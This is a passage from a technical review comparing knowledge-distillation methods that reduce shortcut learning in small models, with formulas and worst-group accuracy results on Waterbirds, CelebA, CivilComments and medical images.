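On Waterbirds, the transplant alone did much worse than ordinary soft labels. A robust last layer is apparently not enough if the student learns the features beneath it from skewed images. With more weight on the conflicting images, the transplant added only about 1 point on Waterbirds and less on CelebA, gains within the variation between runs. Soft labels with upweighting are simpler and seem to work nearly as well.

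Changing the transfer set also helped on Waterbirds. Lee and Lee trained the transplanted student on ImageNet photographs without upweighting, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.1%. This fits the theory that students pick up shortcuts from the transfer set, although ImageNet's much larger size may also have helped. On CelebA, the same change lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because ImageNet's classes have little to do with hair color.

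The full method beat a student debiased directly with group DRO by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA, but did 2.3 points worse on CivilComments. Its teacher also needed group labels. Lee and Lee repeated the test with teachers debiased by Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model twice, giving more weight the second time to its earlier mistakes. In this test, training the small model directly with JTT worked better than distillation on Waterbirds.

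### Finding the exceptions in early layers

*Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) looks for conflicting examples by using the student itself instead of training a separate model. Networks often pick up simple features in their early layers. The researchers attached small classifiers, called readouts, to the layers of a ResNet-18 after one epoch of training on Waterbirds. The readouts on the early layers misclassified nearly every conflicting image.

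Their method repeats this check throughout distillation. After each epoch, a small classifier trains on an early layer of the student. If it labels an example correctly, the example keeps a weight of 1 in the soft-label loss. Otherwise the weight is

w = exp(β · m^α)

where m is the margin between the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities. The numbers α and β control the shape of the curve and the maximum weight. The classifier isn't part of the finished student, so the student stays the same size.

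The margin is there because most of the early mistakes have nothing to do with the shortcut. Only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified examples come from the conflicting groups, but the mistakes on those groups tend to be more confident. In practice, though, the margin seems to matter little. With β = 4, the weights are:

| Margin of the wrong answer | Weight at α = 0.05 | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
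| 0.1 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 17 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose α = 0.05 for Waterbirds, which gives almost every mistake a weight between 35 and 55, close to Lee and Lee's fixed weight of 50. Worst-group accuracy was also almost the same at both settings (90.3% and 89.5%), so the method mostly works by giving extra weight to early mistakes, regardless of the model's confidence.

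In Waterbirds, the two conflicting groups received average weights of 39 and 49, and the other two received 3 and 11. These weights raise the share of conflicting images from 5% of the training set to about 31% of the total weight. In the two-cue example, that would cut the shortcut's log-odds from 2.9 to 0.8. This is below the log-odds of 1.4 for the small model's reading of the real feature, so the model would now follow the real feature.

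The student's worst-group accuracy was 89.8% on Waterbirds, 89.6% on CelebA and 78.3% on CivilComments, which is 8.7, 3.2 and 1.0 points higher than group DRO without a teacher. On Waterbirds, the student's worst group was landbirds on land, where the background matches the bird, so the student no longer seems to depend much on the background.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the baseline results match Lee and Lee's exactly, including the error ranges. Tiwari and colleagues used a slightly different teacher and tuned their own training settings, which could explain part of the gain. Their largest gain, on MNLI, is the least informative because baseline training seems to have gone wrong on that task. The best evidence for using early layers is that, in a test within their own setup, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was lower when the readout used the last layer.

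### Weighting several teachers

An ensemble of models is often more accurate than any one of its members, so distilling several teachers into one student might also make the student more robust. Kenfack and colleagues tested this with ten ResNet-50 teachers and a ResNet-18 student for images, and with BERT and DistilBERT for text. They debiased teachers by retraining the last layer on group-balanced batches from half of the validation set. The students trained only on soft labels for the original skewed data. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

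| Debiasing | Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Teacher | 65.6% | 37.5% | 75.9% |
| | Small model without a teacher | 54.1% | 32.3% | 75.5% |
| | Student, averaged teachers | 46.4% | 28.8% | 74.7% |
| | Student, weighted teachers | 55.0% | 37.6% | 74.7% |
| Last layer retrained | Teacher | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| | Small model without a teacher | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
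| | Student, averaged teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
| | Student, weighted teachers | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |

Ordinary distillation from biased teachers made the student worse than its undistilled baseline, by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.5 on CelebA. The teachers did better than the baseline on the worst group, so a somewhat more robust teacher doesn't guarantee a more robust student.

Averaging debiased teachers also gave worse results than debiasing the small model directly. Kenfack and colleagues suggest that the teachers' combined gradient mostly reduces average error, at the expense of the worst group. But averaging may not be the cause, because the comparison doesn't include a student with only one teacher, and worst-group accuracy tended to rise as the number of averaged teachers grew from 5 to 50. The student's size seems to matter more, since a ResNet-50 student of the averaged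 teachers scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, close to the teachers' 90.9%.

Their remedy gives more weight to teachers that pull the student away from a deliberately biased model. For each example, it calculates how the student's weights would change to match teacher t, and how they would change to match the biased model b. The teacher's weight is

W_t(x) = 1 − cos(∇ℓ_t, ∇ℓ_b)

where ∇ℓ_t and ∇ℓ_b are the gradients of the two distillation losses. Suppose three teachers have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 with the biased model. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, so the third teacher supplies 63% of the training signal. Only the direction of the gradients counts. When Kenfack and colleagues also included their size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.8% to 81.5%.

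Weighting improved on averaging by 5 points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CelebA. But compared with retraining the small model's own last layer, it gained only 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA, and lost 0.6 on CivilComments. With three runs each, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance. Both methods need the same group labels, but weighting requires ten large teachers, while retraining the last layer requires little more than fitting a simple classifier to a small dataset.

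The method is more useful when someone doesn't know which teachers are biased. In ensembles of five teachers, only one of them debiased, it kept worst-group accuracy much higher than averaging did. When all the teachers were biased, it had no good teacher to favor, and the Waterbirds student did no better than its undistilled baseline.

### Copying the reasons for an answer

Two models can give the same answer using different features of the input, so Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, train the student to match a map of how much each pixel contributed to the teacher's output. If the teacher doesn't use the background, its map should show little relevance there, and the student has to avoid using the background to match it.

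Their preferred maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the logit for one class and passes this value back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed:

R_j = Σᵢ (a_j w_ji / zᵢ) · Rᵢ

Here a_j is an input to the layer, w_ji is its weight in output i, and z_i is the sum of all contributions to that output. A small constant keeps the division stable. If an output of 6 is the sum of 4 from a unit that detects beaks and 2 from a unit that detects water, two thirds of its relevance goes back to the beak unit. At the end, every pixel has a relevance score.

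The student's loss is the difference between its map g_S and the teacher's map g_T:

d = ‖g_T − g_S‖₁ / √(‖g_T‖₁ · ‖g_S‖₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and the denominator corrects for differences in scale. Bassi and colleagues average this loss over several resolutions because coarse maps are less noisy. Half the time they explain the class the teacher scores highest, and otherwise another class, so the student also learns why the teacher scores other classes lower.

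They tested the method on three datasets in which every training image contains the shortcut:

- In the first, each handwritten digit always has the same color. The teacher trained on randomly colored digits.
- In the second, each kind of object appears in its own kind of scene. The teacher saw the objects on random noise.
- In the third, one breed of dog always wears a red necktie and another a purple bow tie. The teacher was CLIP, which had no training on these photographs.

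For each dataset, the table compares accuracy with the original link between shortcut and class and accuracy after the researchers switched the links between classes:

| Training | Digits, original | Digits, switched | Scenes, original | Scenes, switched | Dogs, original | Dogs, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 100% | 0.2% | 73.4% | 9.8% | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| Output matching | 100% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 52.4% | 86.1% | 75.2% |
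| Feature matching | 99.9% | 85.1% | 80.3% | 65.2% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| LRP matching | 99.2% | 98.3% | 73.6% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| Teacher | 98.6% | 98.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

LRP matching had the smallest losses on the digits and scenes. On the dogs, its result is hard to distinguish from that of output matching, because the test set has only 101 photographs, which gives each score a standard error of about four points.

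Output matching did surprisingly well on the digits, whereas students trained the same way in the wading-bird experiment were close to guessing. One possible reason is that a teacher's probabilities vary within a class. A 3 that resembles an 8 gets a different soft label from a neat 3, and color doesn't predict that difference. With a tenth of the learning rate, though, output matching lost 37.5 points when the colors were switched, up from 12.7, while LRP matching still lost only about 1 point.

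The student doesn't need clean training or validation images, but it needs a teacher that doesn't rely on the shortcut. Anyone who can train such a teacher on randomly colored digits could also train the small network on them directly, and the comparison doesn't include that simpler option. This objection doesn't apply to CLIP, which already exists, but Bassi and colleagues report that training on the dogs took about 70 hours on one graphics card, with only 160 photographs. In the scene experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher and started from the teacher's weights, so the result doesn't show that a smaller model could learn the same maps.

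The comparison with debiasing methods is also uneven. Group DRO can't separate the shortcut from the label when the two occur together in every training example. Its scores after the switch, 40.3% on the digits and 27.1% on the scenes, come from another study in which 20% of the training images lacked the usual link between shortcut and label. Three methods that penalize attention to the background reached only 26% to 36% on the scenes even when the original link held, so they had barely learned the task.

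### Specialist teachers for medical images

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses a teacher trained on a small, clean part of the dataset. In the main experiments, the teacher learns from 20% of the images, and the student learns from the other 80%, which contain a planted shortcut. Both models are ResNet-18s.

The method attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers in both networks. At every epoch, the student's probes learn the task while the rest of the student stays fixed. Their predictions then allow the student to match the teacher layer by layer:

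L = CE + Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the true labels, pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predictions at layer i, and αᵢ is the weight on that layer. The sum includes the final output layer.

The tasks were to find collapsed lungs in CheXpert X-rays and malignant lesions in photographs of skin. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square, and it appeared in every diseased training image but in no healthy one. The measure is the difference between the share of diseased cases the model detects with the shortcut and the share it detects without it, in percentage points:

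| Training | Lungs, noise | Lungs, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no teacher | 13 | 2 | 41 | 6 |
| Shortcut images, no teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Specialist, final output only | 83 | 66 | 81 | 62 |
| Specialist, output and five earlier layers | 38 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| No teacher, but a penalty on confidence in earlier layers | 35 | 11 | 4 | 7 |

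The third and fourth rows use the same teacher and data, so they are good evidence that it matters what the student is trained to match. SubDistill's results with planted digits also support this.

The student in the last row had no teacher, only a penalty that kept its earlier layers from becoming confident. Its difference was nearly as small as that of the specialist's student, and smaller in two columns. Models that learned the shortcut were overconfident in their intermediate layers, so preventing that overconfidence may be enough to block much of the shortcut, even without a teacher. The specialist mainly improved diagnosis. With the fixed square, its student had an AUC of 0.747 on lungs, compared with 0.677 for the student without a teacher.

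The benefit carried over to X-rays from another hospital, where, after training with the fixed square, the specialist's student had an AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.548 for ordinary training. A specialist trained on only 56 clean skin images still substantially reduced shortcut use. But the teacher's images must be very clean if the shortcut is easy to see. When the fixed square or the noise appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images, the student did noticeably worse.

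Group DRO and JTT performed poorly in this study. When the fixed square appeared in 95% of diseased X-rays, their differences in detection were 98 and 95 points, compared with 9 for the specialist's student. But the researchers did not tune these methods beyond the recommended settings, and the methods had no separate set of clean images to learn from. A stronger comparison would fine-tune the small model on the specialist's clean images. The specialist's own scores would also be useful, since a teacher of the same size could replace the student.

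Most of the tests used validation images in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes. In an experiment on synthetic brain scans, the validation images had the same bias as the training images. The specialist still reduced the difference in detection, but the difference remained larger than with training on unbiased scans.

The teachers in these experiments were the same size as the students or smaller, so none of the experiments tests ordinary compression. Small teachers are practical here because a large network might overfit a few dozen clean images.

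### Pushing the student away from an early teacher

In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) train the student to avoid shortcuts. Networks tend to learn easy features first, so the researchers save a copy of the teacher 15% of the way through training and treat features as likely shortcuts if the early copy emphasizes them and the finished teacher doesn't.

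The first of their two losses makes the student's features for an image resemble the finished teacher's more than the early copy's:

L₁ = −log( exp(s·f/τ) / [exp(s·f/τ) + exp(s·e/τ) + Σ exp(s·f′/τ)] )

Here s, f and e are the features that the student, the finished teacher and the early copy produce for the same image, all scaled to length 1. f′ are the finished teacher's features for other images, and τ is the temperature, set to 0.07. The loss falls as s moves toward f and away from e.

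The second loss looks for directions that the teacher's features moved along during training. It calculates the change from the finished teacher to the early copy for each image, then finds the four directions that account for most of this change. With these directions as the columns of U, the loss is

L₂ = max(0, ‖Uᵀs‖ − 0.1)

so the student pays a penalty if too much of its representation lies along them. Training also uses the true labels and ordinary soft labels.

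The method assumes that the teacher's features consist of a shortcut part and a robust part at right angles to each other, and that the shortcut part changes more during training. Raza and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the four directions lie in the shortcut part. If the teacher changes most by learning something useful, the second loss could penalize useful features, because it doesn't distinguish what the teacher gained from what it dropped.

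The assumption is also doubtful for the shortcuts in Waterbirds or MNLI. A teacher trained on skewed data is unlikely to stop using a background that predicts the label 95% of the time. If it uses the background both early and late, the background won't appear in the difference between the two copies, so the method won't find it.

Raza and colleagues support their assumption with measurements of the student's features. One is the average cosine between these features and the direction of change, which is the early copy's features minus the finished teacher's. The cosine is −0.36 for their student and about zero for ordinary distillation. But any student that resembles the finished teacher more than the early copy will tend to have a negative cosine. The measurement therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it doesn't show that the student is avoiding shortcuts.

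On ordinary images, the method had the highest accuracy for 10 of 13 teacher-student pairs and beat plain distillation for 12. There is much less evidence about shortcuts. Texture can be a shortcut, and in a test that changed the texture of the images, a ResNet-18 student scored 49.1%, compared with 48.1% for plain distillation. Raza and colleagues call this difference modest. The experiments don't measure worst-group accuracy on a dataset with a known shortcut, or compare the method with debiasing the student directly.

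CIFAR-100-C measures how well models handle blur, noise and similar image damage, which can cause errors even in a model that uses no shortcuts. Anti-Shortcut Distillation had the lowest corruption error of eight methods for three of six pairs. Its error was 0.2 to 0.8 points lower than that of plain distillation for five pairs and 0.5 points higher for the other.

It is also unclear how much the early copy contributes. One comparison is supposed to use other images, rather than the early copy, as the examples to avoid, but its listed scores are identical to those for plain distillation. CRD, an existing method that contrasts different images without an early copy, is a better reference. For one pair on CIFAR-100, Anti-Shortcut Distillation gained 1.33 points over plain distillation but only 0.24 over CRD. On TinyImageNet, another image dataset, it gained 1.64 points over plain distillation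 and 0.98 over CRD.

### Where the information about shortcuts comes from

The methods get the information they need to counter a shortcut from different places:

| Method | Source of robustness | Clean or group-labeled validation data | Comparison with direct debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer transplant | Teacher trained with group labels | Needed to choose the weights | Better on images, worse on toxic comments |
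| Early readouts | Teacher trained with group labels | Needed to tune and stop training | Better, but with baselines from another study |
| Teacher weighting | Teachers retrained on group-balanced data | Half of the set used to debias the teachers | No clear difference |
| Explanation matching | Robust teacher or cleaned images | Not needed | No comparison using the same clean images |
| Specialist teacher | Small clean dataset | Used in most tests | Better, but the other methods had no clean subset |
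| Anti-Shortcut Distillation | Early copy of the teacher | Not needed | Not tested |

Most of these methods shift the work of identifying the shortcut from the student to the teacher. This helps if a robust teacher already exists, or if the group labels are no longer available when the student trains. Otherwise, a developer could use the same labels or clean images to debias the small model directly. In the fairest comparison of the two approaches, Kenfack and colleagues found that distilling from ten teachers gave little or no clear benefit over retraining one layer of the small model.
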